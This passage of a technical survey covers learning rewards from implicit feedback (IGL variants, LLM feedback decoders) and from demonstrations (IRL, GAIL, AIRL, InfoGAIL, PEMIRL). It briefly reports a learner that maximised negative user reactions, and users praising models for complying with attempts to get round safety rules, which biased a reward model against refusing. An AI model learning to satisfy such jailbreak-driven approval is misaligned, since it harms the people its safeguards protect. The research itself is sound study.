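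The decoder's inputs matter much more. Adding the context and action lowers performance by 19 points without noise and 29 under independent noise, even though the decoder could ignore the extra inputs. This drop would be expected if the decoder split the rounds by something irrelevant. In the digit game, random guesses succeed 10% of the time, so the true reward carries 0.469 bits. A decoder that outputs 1 whenever the guess is below 5 carries a full bit without using either picture. With exact information terms and no noise, this useless decoder scores higher than the true reward once β exceeds about 0.9, and Hu and colleagues used β = 10.

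This doesn't prove that irrelevant splits caused the poor results. A policy trained on such a split would be right about 10% of the time, so an average of 62.5% without noise means many runs must have learned some other reward. The richer decoder may also be harder to train, since it has to process a second picture. Hu and colleagues tested it only at β = 10. Running it at a value such as 0.5 would help distinguish between these explanations, because the objective would then rank the true reward above the irrelevant split.

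The preprint's tables also disagree on two results in this comparison, both for feedback-only decoders with KL terms. The table on decoder inputs gives 69.3 ± 10.9 when the noise depends on context and 72.1 ± 10.2 when it depends on both context and action. Every other table gives 72.1 ± 10.2 and 65.2 ± 16.3 for the same two settings. The repeated 72.1 ± 10.2 suggests that a figure was entered one row too low. The table above uses the more common values, which reduce the feedback-only decoder's advantage when the noise depends on both from 12.7 points to 5.8, about one standard error. The advantage in the other four rows is large with either set of figures.

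### One game, and no replication

Hu and colleagues report in the abstract of the published version that their method performs better than the earlier algorithm on "several reinforcement learning settings". All are versions of the same digit game. The feedback consists of small pictures of isolated symbols, and the latent reward is always whether the guess was right. None of the experiments uses brain recordings or real people's reactions, the kinds of feedback found in the applications that motivate the method.

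There appears to be no published replication of VI-IGL and no later direct comparison with it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithms on a digit game with 60,000 rounds, where a right guess produced a picture of the digit after the true one and a wrong guess produced a picture of the digit before it. Over four runs, accuracy was 75.9% when the policy learned from random guesses and 90.3% when it chose its own guesses after an initial random phase. These percentages cannot be compared with those of Hu and colleagues, because the game uses different feedback and the models are convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues discuss VI-IGL both in this paper and in their 2026 work on multi-step tasks, but did not include it in either set of experiments.

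## What if feedback depends on the person or on the action taken?

VI-IGL can fail when the feedback shows who is reacting. Suppose two people share the four-answer assistant, each present half the time, and a webcam supplies the feedback. Every picture shows a smile or a frown and also which person is sitting there. Both people log in under their own names, so the context also identifies them. A decoder that outputs 1 whenever the first person is on camera therefore carries one bit about the context. This beats the smile's 0.412 bits, just as the decoder that recognised Spanish replies did.

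The chain rule shows where the extra information comes from:

I(X,A; R_ψ) = I(X; R_ψ) + I(A; R_ψ | X)

Recognising the person scores 1 on I(X; R_ψ) and 0 on I(A; R_ψ | X). Reading the expression scores 0 on the first, because random picks please both people equally often, and 0.412 on the second. The assistant can choose its answers but not its users, so I(X; R_ψ) doesn't help it choose an answer. Training on I(A; R_ψ | X) alone removes the problem.

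Conditioning on the context does not help when the feedback reveals the action. Suppose the webcam also records where the user is looking. A decoder can then output 1 whenever the pick came from the top half of the list. This label also carries a full bit of information, but only about the action. Conditioning on the action instead fixes this. The table shows how many bits of information four decoders carry.

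| The decoder outputs 1 for | About context and action | About the action, given the context | About the context, given the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smile | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| The first person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A pick from the top half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The first person or a top-half pick, but not both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why no choice of conditioning works for all feedback. If a reaction can reveal both the person and the pick, a decoder can combine them into a label that scores higher than the smile on every measure. Maghakian and colleagues call the problem intractable when feedback may depend on context and action in any way. The methods below therefore allow feedback to depend on one or the other, but not both.

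### When the feedback contains the action

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* assumes that feedback depends on the reward and the action, but not on the context once those two are known. Brain-computer interfaces are the main motivation. If a machine guesses which number someone is thinking of and displays its guess, the person's brain responds both to the number on the screen and to whether the guess is right.

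The paper gives an example that defeats Xie and colleagues' original objective. There are ten contexts and ten actions, both numbered, and the right action has the same number as the context. The feedback is the action's number after a wrong choice and the next number up after a right one, with 10 wrapping round to 1. A policy that is always right produces each number a tenth of the time, and so does random play. No decoder can tell the two apart, so the best policy scores 0. A policy that always chooses action 1 produces a 1 in nine rounds out of ten. With a decoder that looks for a 1, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right no more often than random play. (The paper gives 0.9, for a decoder that looks for a 2, but this policy produces a 2 in only a tenth of rounds. The conclusion survives the slip.)

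The paper's own method, AI-IGL, sorts the log by action and treats each action separately. For each one it fits a predictor f, which estimates the reward from the context, and a decoder ψ, which estimates it from the feedback. The two should agree, but they can agree trivially by both outputting 0 all the time. The objective therefore subtracts their disagreement on shuffled pairs, in which the feedback comes from another round with the same action:

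minimise E_real[(f(X) − ψ(Y))²] − E_shuffled[(f(X) − ψ(Y))²]

The squared terms cancel, which leaves −2 times the covariance of f and ψ. Under the paper's assumption, this covariance is

ρ(1 − ρ) × Δf × Δψ

where ρ is the share of rounds with this action that succeed, and Δf and Δψ are how much higher each function's average output is after a success than after a failure. For the assistant's habit of picking the first answer, ρ is 0.25. The best predictor has a Δf of 1 and the smile decoder a Δψ of 0.8, so the covariance is 0.15. A decoder that detects picks from the top half of the list gives the same output in all of these rounds, so its covariance is zero. Covariance is doing the job of the last column of the table above.

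Reversing both functions leaves the covariance unchanged, so the direction must be determined another way, and now separately for each action. AI-IGL settles each decoder's direction much as VI-IGL does, by checking whether its average output exceeds one half, here under a baseline policy. This works if the designer knows that each action, taken on its own, fails more than half the time. In the example, each position is right for a quarter of the questions, so the rule orients all four decoders correctly. The rule would still fail for the polite user who smiles at most wrong answers. The paper's theorem excludes such users by requiring a decoder that recovers the reward perfectly from the feedback and the action.

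Separate decoders need more data. The bound on the policy's shortfall scales with √(K³/N) for K actions and N rounds, though according to the paper, separate models for each action could improve the dependence on K. The expected reward of each action must also vary between contexts; otherwise the context does not help predict the reaction.

In experiments, AI-IGL did much better on larger datasets. Across 271 classification datasets with at least three classes, the feedback was a pair of numbers giving the guess and whether it was right. A contextual bandit given the true reward averaged 58.0% accuracy, AI-IGL 35.7%, and the original method 15.7%, which is worse than the 25.3% from always giving the same answer. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, AI-IGL averaged 50.1% and the bandit 58.4%.

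A second experiment simulated the number-guessing task. The simulated person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9, and the feedback mixes brain activity from seeing the guess with activity from judging it. With 666 trials, AI-IGL reached 89.1% accuracy at 1% noise and 64.3% at 10%, while the original method stayed at chance, about 33%. The simulator uses real brain scans, but nobody used the system in real time.

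### Predicting the action from the reaction

Maghakian and colleagues assume the opposite. Feedback may depend on the context, but it does not depend on the action once the context and the reward are known. In a recommender system, where the context is the user and the action is the item shown, this means that people may express themselves differently, but each person reacts the same way to everything they like. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates this with a dog that wags its tail at dinner and a cat that wags its tail in anger at being served kibble.

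Their method, IGL-P, trains a model to predict which action the system took from the context and the feedback that followed. They call this inverse kinematics, after the robotics problem of working out a movement from the position it led to. It helps because, under their assumption, feedback and action are connected only through the reward. If a reaction makes the action easier to guess, it must be revealing something about the reward. By Bayes' rule,

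P(a | x,y) = Σ P(r | x,y) × P(a | x,r), with the sum over the values of r

The first factor is a reward decoder. The second says which actions lead to each reward. For the four-answer assistant, picking at random, the probabilities are:

| | The right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reaction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a smile | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| After a frown | 0.036 | 0.321 |

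IGL-P then assigns a reward of 1 if the reaction more than doubles the probability of the action taken. The factor of two comes from assuming that more than half of the rounds in each context are failures. P(a | x, r = 0) cannot exceed P(a | x) divided by the share of failures, so a failure cannot double an action's probability. This argument requires feedback that identifies the reward with certainty, and the smiling user's feedback does not.

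The rule still works well in the example. The threshold is 0.5, and only a right answer followed by a smile passes it. A wrong answer followed by a mistaken smile correctly gets 0. The decoded reward is therefore wrong in 2.5% of rounds, compared with 10% for reading the face alone. The rule does better because the model has learned which answer is right for each question, which is most of what the policy has to learn. Earlier, a decoder given the context and action could ignore the feedback. Ignoring it has no benefit here, because the question alone doesn't help predict an answer picked uniformly at random. With only two answers, the threshold would be 1, which no probability can exceed, so the rule would never assign a reward.

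Maghakian and colleagues do not describe inverse kinematics in terms of mutual information, but the connection is short. When actions are uniformly random, the uncertainty about the action given the context is log K. Applying the Barber–Agakov bound within each context gives

I(A;Y | X) ≥ log K + E[log q(A | X,Y)]

where q is the model's predicted probability. In the example, log₂ 4 is 2 bits, and the exact probabilities in the table leave 1.588 bits of uncertainty, so the bound gives 0.412 bits, as it should. Training the model by maximum likelihood, as Maghakian and colleagues do, therefore tightens a lower bound on I(A;Y | X). The rule for assigning rewards has a similar reading. The logarithm of an action's new probability over its old one is the information that this particular reaction provides about this particular action, and doubling the probability takes one bit. A round counts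 as a success if the reaction provides more than one bit of evidence for the action taken.

In practice, the logged actions often come from a good policy rather than from uniform random choice. Maghakian and colleagues correct for this by weighting each round by 1/(K × P(a | x)), which imitates uniform choice.

The bound applies only to models trained with logarithmic loss. Zhang and colleagues (2024) use squared loss instead in their theory and digit experiments. The true probabilities are still the best prediction, but the improvement over guessing measures dependence by Pearson's χ² divergence. In the example, squared loss falls from 0.75 to 0.607. The difference, 0.143, is a quarter of the χ² divergence of 0.571 between the real and shuffled data.

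### When dislikes are as rare as likes

Maghakian and colleagues found in production data that a version of IGL-P with two reward values sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback. People ignore most of what a recommender shows them, so an item that provokes a dislike is as unusual as one that earns a like, and either reaction makes the item easy to guess. AIhub gives the example of a dog terrified of the neighbour's lawnmower. The dog seldom shakes with fear, so a two-value learner treats shaking as a sign of success and acts to produce more of it.

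IGL-P(3) adds a third reward value, so the reward is 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. It now assumes that indifference is the usual outcome. To tell the two rare outcomes apart, the method needs some feedback that the designer knows is negative, such as a press of the dislike button. This feedback is a partial label, so the method no longer learns the meaning of every signal by itself.

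Many dissatisfied people never press the button. The designer supplies an estimate α of the share who do, and IGL-P(3) assigns a reward of −1/α to a rare outcome with a known negative signal and 1 to any other rare outcome. If α is correctly set to 0.2, a fifth of the dissatisfied reactions get −5 and the rest wrongly get 1, which averages −0.2. This is below the 0 for indifference, so the policy learns to avoid causing dissatisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues simulated users who disliked 20% of the items that dissatisfied them and skipped the other 80%. IGL-P(3) quickly learned to satisfy these users, while the two-value version swung between pleasing and annoying them.

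Two further simulations tested feedback that differs between people. In the first, 100 users communicated with 100 words, and half of the users gave every word the opposite meaning. The model sorted both the users and the words into the correct groups. The second simulated readers of five news outlets' Facebook pages, with the angry reaction as the known negative signal. This simulation compared IGL-P(3) with policies that maximised emoji reactions or comments, two rewards modelled on Facebook's past ones. Maximising comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of the five outlets, while IGL-P(3) served all five groups about equally well. However, Maghakian and colleagues constructed the readers' satisfaction from aggregate reaction counts and then generated reactions that depended only on the type of reader and the reward, so this simulation satisfies the method's main assumption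 by design.

The production data came from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The table shows each policy's feedback, with 95% confidence intervals, relative to the existing system, which used a hand-designed reward.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, three values | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |
| IGL-P, two values | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |

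Matching a reward that engineers had refined over many years is a good result. The estimated rate of dislikes for IGL-P(3) is 7% higher than for the production policy, with a wide interval, so these figures don't support AIhub's report of fewer negative signals. There is better evidence that IGL-P(3) improves on a policy trained only on clicks. Its relative rate of dislikes was 0.92, compared with 1.31 for the click policy, and it also received more clicks.

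### A ramp instead of a step

IGL-P was introduced without guarantees. Zhang and colleagues provided the first ones in 2024, for personalised feedback with two reward values, and in doing so found a weakness in the threshold. A model trained on finite data only approximates the true probabilities, so a tiny error near the threshold can change the decoded reward from 1 to 0.

They place the threshold using two limits from their identifiability assumption, both of which the designer has to know. The first, α (not the α in IGL-P(3)), caps the sum of the actions' expected rewards. The second, θ, is the minimum expected reward of the best action. After a failure, no action's probability can exceed 1/(K − α). After a success with the best action, that action's probability is at least θ/α. For the four-answer assistant with perfectly reliable reactions, these bounds are 1/3 and 1. A threshold of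 1 would reject a right answer if the model gave it a probability of 0.97.

Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp. The decoded reward is 0 up to the midpoint between the two limits, then rises in a straight line to 1 at θ/α. In the example, it rises from 0 at 2/3 to 1 at 1, so an estimate of 0.97 decodes to a reward of 0.91. They call this a Lipschitz estimator, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, here 3.

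If the model's probabilities are right and the feedback identifies the reward with certainty, the estimator never overstates the reward and is exact for the best action. It can badly understate the value of other actions. Suppose one answer satisfies the user 90% of the time, another 30% and the remaining two never. After a success, the probabilities of the first two are 0.75 and 0.25. The ramp runs from 0.55 to 0.75, so successes with the 90% answer count in full, while those with the 30% answer count as zero. The best answer still has the highest decoded reward, which is enough for choosing actions, but the decoded rewards would poorly reflect how satisfied people were.

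Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this estimator, regret grows at most on the order of T^(2/3), the same rate that Xie and colleagues proved for impersonal feedback. Their first algorithm explores at random, fits the decoder and the policy, and then follows the policy. Their second explores at random only until it has a decoder, then tries each action less often the further its predicted reward falls below the best. Both have the same rate in theory, but the second was much more accurate on the digit game, at 90.3% against 75.9%.

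It is less certain that the ramp itself helps. With a step instead, the two algorithms reached accuracies of 89.4% and 72.6%, which are 0.9 and 3.3 points lower. Zhang and colleagues ran each version only four times, and both differences are within about 1.3 standard errors, though they call the improvement clear. The theoretical argument for the ramp is stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

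They also tested the second algorithm on text. For each of 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a 32-billion-parameter language model wrote one good answer and a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote four bad ones. The larger model then played the user and wrote a satisfied or dissatisfied reply to each answer. A third model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned inverse kinematics from half of the questions, and its decoded rewards were used to train a policy on the other half. The policy's true reward rose during training, and the decoded reward stayed below it, as the theory predicts. However, the simulated user always knew the correct verdict, which real users often don't.

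### One reaction after several steps

A conversation can take several turns before the user shows whether it worked. The 2026 extension by Zhang and colleagues covers this case under fairly strict conditions. Only the final step can earn a reward, and feedback must depend on the context, the final state and the reward, but not on the path to that state. The context, such as who the user is, must not affect how actions change the conversation's state. The condition that most actions fail now applies to each final state separately, except where every action is equally good and the designer supplies the value.

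The method first learns to reach each final state by temporarily rewarding arrival there, and drops the states it can rarely reach. In each remaining state, it takes random final actions and trains an inverse-kinematics model. This model now also identifies the states where the choice of action makes no difference. In those states, the reaction does not help predict the action, so all K probabilities stay at 1/K. The decoder assigns the designer's value in those states, uses the ramp in the others, and moves smoothly between the two when the probabilities are only slightly uneven.

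The extra exploration raises the regret bound to order T^(3/4), ignoring a term that depends on how the reward model learns. Halving the average loss per round then takes about sixteen times as many rounds, instead of eight. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

The first experiment is a three-step game with five actions. One action keeps the game on track with probability 0.9 at each step, and the others do so with probability 0.1. The feedback equals the final reward in 70% of games and its opposite in the other 30%, depending on the context. The best policy earns 0.9³ = 0.729 on average, and random play earns about 0.02. After 40,000 games of policy learning, the method approached 0.7. The second experiment used about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, each reduced to a clarifying question and a booking. A language model wrote the wrong alternatives.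 The average reward reached 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfect policy. These results are encouraging, but the conversations in the second experiment were only two turns long.

### Language models as decoders

These methods all have to assume that success is unusual because they start with no information about what a reaction means. A language model can already recognise "not again" as a complaint. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, used this ability in a game where a person describes several abstract shapes out of ten and a model has to select them over a number of turns. After each round of games, they prompted a language model to judge from the person's next messages whether the person approved of each move. They then trained the playing model on the moves with positive feedback.

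Over six rounds, the share of games that succeeded rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. Players could have been learning to give better instructions, so Chen and colleagues brought the original model back during the last round. It succeeded in only 33% of games, so better instructions can't explain most of the gain.

The decoder was the same 8-billion-parameter model that had initially played the game poorly. Chen and colleagues argue that people express approval and frustration in a fairly narrow range of ways, so a model can understand the reaction without understanding the task. When the decoder labelled a move positive, human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time that the reaction was at least neutral. Adding negative feedback to the training made the results worse. A complaint rules out one move but gives little information about which of the many others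 would have been right.

Feedback in open-ended chat is harder to decode. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to sort user messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, and it agreed with human labels only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. The amount of feedback found also depends on how it is defined. Their annotators, who counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as negative, found feedback in more than half of the later messages in long conversations. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter classifier on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, one of the two datasets Liu and colleagues used, and labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive.

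Peng and colleagues turned such labels into 186,000 training examples for a reward model, which can score a response without a reaction to it. Their 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a benchmark of hard comparisons, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model they tested. On an easier benchmark, it scored lower than most of the conventional models.

They also found that feedback can depend on the action. Users often react angrily when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, so a complaint after a refusal means something different from a complaint after an ordinary answer. A language model found and corrected 572 labels affected by this, about 0.3% of the data. For the 4-billion-parameter version, leaving out this correction reduced accuracy on requests that should be refused from 90.4% to 28.5% and raised accuracy on harmless requests from 72.0% to 97.0%, because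 the reward model became biased against refusing. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error in positive feedback, where users praised models for complying with attempts to get round their safety rules.

A language model can also learn from a reaction without assigning it a label. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* calculates how probable the model's response was originally, and how probable it becomes when the prompt also includes the user's follow-up, with an instruction to use it as guidance. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each word according to

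log π(response | conversation, follow-up) − log π(response | conversation)

This looks like the ratio in inverse kinematics, but a complaint has the opposite effect. The follow-up "I said YES or NO only" makes a long sentence more probable under an inverse-kinematics model, which infers which response led to the follow-up, but less probable under the prompted model, which infers what it should have written. The direction of the effect comes from the instruction and the model's ability to interpret English.

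The paper's theoretical argument does not account for this difference. It shows that the log ratio equals the user's latent reward minus a normalising term if users choose their messages noisily rationally and the prompted model behaves like a Bayesian posterior. But a true posterior is an inverse-kinematics model, so the average log ratio for a response would be the KL divergence between the distribution of follow-ups to that response and the distribution of follow-ups overall. This is high for any response that draws unusual reactions, good or bad. In the four-answer example, it is 1.15 bits for a right answer and 0.17 for a wrong one, but only because right answers are rare. If three of the four answers were acceptable, the single bad answer would score 1.15. The method's practical success therefore depends on the prompted model not behaving like a true posterior.

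The practical gains are mostly modest. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7% and slightly lowered performance on hard prompts. Personalisation worked much better. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and when the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Unrelated follow-ups barely changed the model. The paper warns that the method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

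Other recent methods get the direction from different sources. *UPSHIFT* uses the order of responses, assuming that the one after a correction is better, on average, than the one before. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines the user's next message with a check on whether the agent completed the task. This raised average performance across nine kinds of task, but most of the gain came from telecom support, where the reactions were especially informative, and performance fell in some areas. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also uses each person's long-term conversation history, which has the same role as the context in IGL-P.

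A language model prompted to decode feedback interprets a reply by its usual meaning, so it will misread users with private conventions, like the simulated users who gave every word the opposite meaning. Inverse kinematics can learn those conventions but may confuse approval with disapproval when most answers are acceptable, as they now are for a good chatbot. One way to combine the two methods would be to have a language model pick out only the unmistakable complaints and use those as the known negative signals in IGL-P(3).

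## Can rewards be learned from demonstrations and commands in the same way?

Rewards can be learned from demonstrations and commands only partly in the same way as from reactions. A reaction follows something the machine did, so the machine can vary its actions and measure how the reactions change. Demonstrations and commands instead come from a person pursuing their own goal. Maximising mutual information can sort this behaviour into kinds, but turning those kinds into rewards requires either a model of how people act on their goals or examples whose goals are already known.

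### Fitting a reward by likelihood

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. Its most popular form assumes noisily rational choice and selects the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from the many policies that match the demonstrator on some list of features, such as how often a driver changes lanes. They choose the one with the highest causal entropy H(π), which measures how random the policy's own choices are. It leaves out randomness in the environment, because counting that would favour actions with risky outcomes.

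Turning the matching requirement into a penalty gives

min over r, max over π of H(π) + E_π[r] − E_demo[r]

where r is a weighted sum of the features. The penalty weights are therefore the weights of a reward function. The standard algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward by one small step.

Take the four-answer question again, but let a person answer while the machine watches. The person is right 75% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Let the reward be w for the right answer and 0 for the others. The best policy for a given w is right with probability exp(w) / (exp(w) + 3). Substituting this policy into the objective leaves

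log(exp(w) + 3) − 0.75w

which is smallest at w = ln 9, or about 2.2. At that point the policy is also right 75% of the time. The same expression is the average negative log-likelihood of the person's answers, so the min-max problem and the likelihood problem are one and the same. The fit recovers only the product of κ and the reward. Someone who cared half as much but chose twice as reliably would give identical answers.

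The maximisation over policies replaces a sum over everything the person could have done. That sum has four terms here, but for a car in traffic it has too many to write out. A trained policy estimates the sum from below, which creates the same risk as the weak critic G in VI-IGL. If the policy fails to find a behaviour whose reward is too high, training does not lower that reward.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to imitation

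Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reversed the order of the two optimisations, so that the policy is the main product and the reward is a by-product. The swap is valid if any function of state and action may serve as the reward, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes in restating the result. With a suitable penalty on the reward, the problem becomes

min over π, max over d of E_π[log d(S,A)] + E_demo[log(1 − d(S,A))] − λH(π)

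Here the discriminator d is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner instead of the demonstrator, and λ sets the weight on randomness. The method is called GAIL.

The quantity that GAIL minimises, which Ho and Ermon describe as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also a mutual information. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the discriminator sees a sample from the learner or from the demonstrator. With the best discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal twice the information that the sample carries about the coin, minus a constant, and GAIL trains the policy to bring that information to zero. A learner that answers the four-answer question at random is right 25% of the time and the demonstrator is right 75% of the time, so each sample carries 0.189 bits about which of them produced it.

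On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of nine control tasks, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while plain supervised copying never passed 60% of the demonstrator's performance. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL leaves no reward for a new learner to optimise, because a perfectly trained discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

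Their remedy, AIRL, builds a reward into the discriminator. It estimates the probability that a sample came from the demonstrator as

exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π is the current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm already knows. When the policy matches the demonstrator, this probability is 0.5 everywhere, as before, but only because f has become the logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy. In the example, f is −0.29 for the right answer and −2.48 for each wrong one. The gap is 2.2, the same reward difference that the likelihood fit gave.

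In tasks with several steps, f measures how good an action is in the training environment, so it can mislead a learner if the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a correction for what happens next. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states connect in a way that meets a technical condition, and the true reward depends only on the state.

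### Adding a hidden code

Demonstrations often come from several people or cover several tasks, but the methods above all assume one demonstrator with one reward. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input, a hidden code M that stays fixed throughout each trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions). The policy could ignore this code, so InfoGAIL adds a second term that rewards mutual information between the code and the trajectory. It estimates this information using the Barber–Agakov bound, with a classifier q(M | τ) that predicts the code from the trajectory. To save computation, the classifier used in practice takes one state and action at a time instead of a whole trajectory.

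InfoGAIL's imitation term removes information about whether the learner or the demonstrator is acting, while its code term adds information about which code the learner was given. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), a software toolkit, groups methods for training without a hand-written reward into the same two families, divergence minimisation and information maximisation.

Li and colleagues recorded a person driving in a simulator. In one set of 80 trajectories, the driver overtook another car on either the left or the right. Using a code with two possible values and no labels, InfoGAIL learned to overtake on the left under one value and on the right under the other. Its classifier assigned 81.9% of the driver's states and actions to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for standard clustering and 90.8% for a neural network trained on the true labels. Plain GAIL blended the two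 manoeuvres, passing on the right and then swerving left.

The paper also reports a policy that drove 1,227 units before crashing, slightly further than the human driver's 1,204. That experiment used no hidden code and added a hand-written reward for speed, so it isn't evidence that the information term helps.

InfoGAIL learns policies, not rewards. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, which combines the hidden code with AIRL. The code is now meant to indicate which task a demonstration shows, and the reward function takes it as an input. After training on many unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks, PEMIRL should be able to infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration.

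Yu and colleagues start from three requirements. The code should carry information about the trajectories that the learned reward produces. Those trajectories should match the demonstrator's for each code. And the classifier q should approximate the true probability of a code given a trajectory. Giving all three equal weight, they minimise

−I(M;τ) + E[D(p_demo(τ | M) ‖ p_r(τ | M))] + E[D(p_r(M | τ) ‖ q(M | τ))]

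where p_r is the distribution of trajectories under noisily rational behaviour with reward r. The first and third terms both contain log p_r(M | τ), which nobody can compute, but with opposite signs, so it cancels. Dropping the entropy of the code, which they treat as a constant, leaves the task of maximising

−E[D(p_demo(τ | M) ‖ p_r(τ | M))] + E[log q(M | τ)]

The first term is the likelihood fit of ordinary IRL, done separately for each code. In practice, AIRL's discriminator handles this fit. The second term is the information term from InfoGAIL.

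### What the code adds, and what it distorts

Yu and colleagues tested the learned rewards by changing the environment after the demonstration. In a maze, they moved the barrier to the other side, so copying the demonstrated route no longer worked. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The table shows the average true return, where higher is better.

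| | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's policy, used directly | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on a version of InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Only PEMIRL's reward led to a policy that did the task. In the unchanged environments, it did about as well as the imitation methods, so its advantage lies in what it learns about goals rather than in better copying. Removing the information term lowered the maze result from −14.1 to −39.2. (The full method scored −9.0 in the main comparison and −14.1 in this one, which appears to use the same task. The drop is large either way.)

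The information term has a side effect that Yu and colleagues do not discuss. It raises the reward of trajectories that make the code easy to guess, whether or not the demonstrator behaves that way. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, the code identifies the task, and the demonstrator reaches the right goal 90% of the time. The likelihood term alone gives a reward gap of 2.2 between the goals. Adding the information term at full weight widens the gap to 3.8, which implies a demonstrator who is right 98% of the time. Yu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, which gives a gap of 2.4. This distortion is small and does not change which goal has the higher reward, but it would matter more if this reward later had to be traded off against another.

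### When the code captures style instead of purpose

In the overtaking experiment, the driver had the same goal whether passing the other car on the left or the right. The code recorded how the driver passed rather than this goal. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) describes InfoGAIL's codes in general as corresponding to different demonstrators.

Maximising mutual information cannot correct this on its own. For example, suppose half of a group of drivers are heading for one town and half for another. Among those heading for each town, half always overtake on the left and half on the right. A trajectory always shows the overtaking side, but it indicates the intended town correctly only 90% of the time, because some drivers miss their exit. A two-valued code that records the side carries 1 bit about the trajectory, while one that records the intended town carries 0.53 bits, so maximising mutual information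 selects the side. A larger code could record both, but it would not identify the town as the goal.

Fitting a reward for each code also does not show whether the demonstrators want different things. A reward for overtaking on the left explains the behaviour of drivers who do so, and it may be correct if they enjoy it. But they might also do it out of habit, or because they learned to drive in another country, and the demonstrations would look the same. PEMIRL's experiments avoid this problem because Yu and colleagues generated all the demonstrations by training experts with a single algorithm. The experts' rewards differed only in the goal, so the task was the main difference the code could capture.

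To separate goals from habits, we need a roughly correct model of how a reward produces behaviour. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) measured the mutual information between a simulated demonstrator's reward and its behaviour, and compared settled demonstrators with ones still learning the task. In their simplest case, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana. If the outcomes become completely random, a settled demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers, but a learner's choices still reveal something because they depend on the outcomes it has just seen. After getting an apple, a learner that prefers apples tends to repeat the action, while one that prefers bananas tends to switch.

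The information is useful only to an observer who knows that the demonstrator is learning. Giles and Chan tested this in a small grid world with 25 possible rewards, where a random guess has a 4% chance of being right. They had an observer treat a learning demonstrator as settled, and then a settled demonstrator as learning. After 181 demonstrations, the observer gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% in both cases. Giles and Chan note that mutual information stops being a valid measure of performance when the observer's model is wrong. It measures what could be learned by an ideal observer who already knows how the demonstrator behaves.

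Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. An observer who knew the demonstrator was learning, but had the wrong setting for the learning rule, usually still raised the probability of the true reward well above 4%. This is encouraging for IRL on real people, because nobody knows exactly how they learn.

### When the goals are already known

Another way round the problem is to learn from behaviour whose goal is on record. The simplest case is a machine that sets its own goals. DISCERN, introduced by Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, picks an image G from its past observations, acts for a fixed number of steps and ends in a final state S_T. The aim is for the final state to reveal which goal the machine was given:

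I(G; S_T) = H(G) + E[log p(G | S_T)] ≥ H(G) + E[log q(G | S_T)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound once more. The machine chooses its goals from a fixed distribution, so H(G) does not depend on the policy or on q. What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the machine receives a reward of

log q(goal | final state)

at the end of each attempt and nothing before that. Training q to name the right goal therefore amounts to training a reward function.

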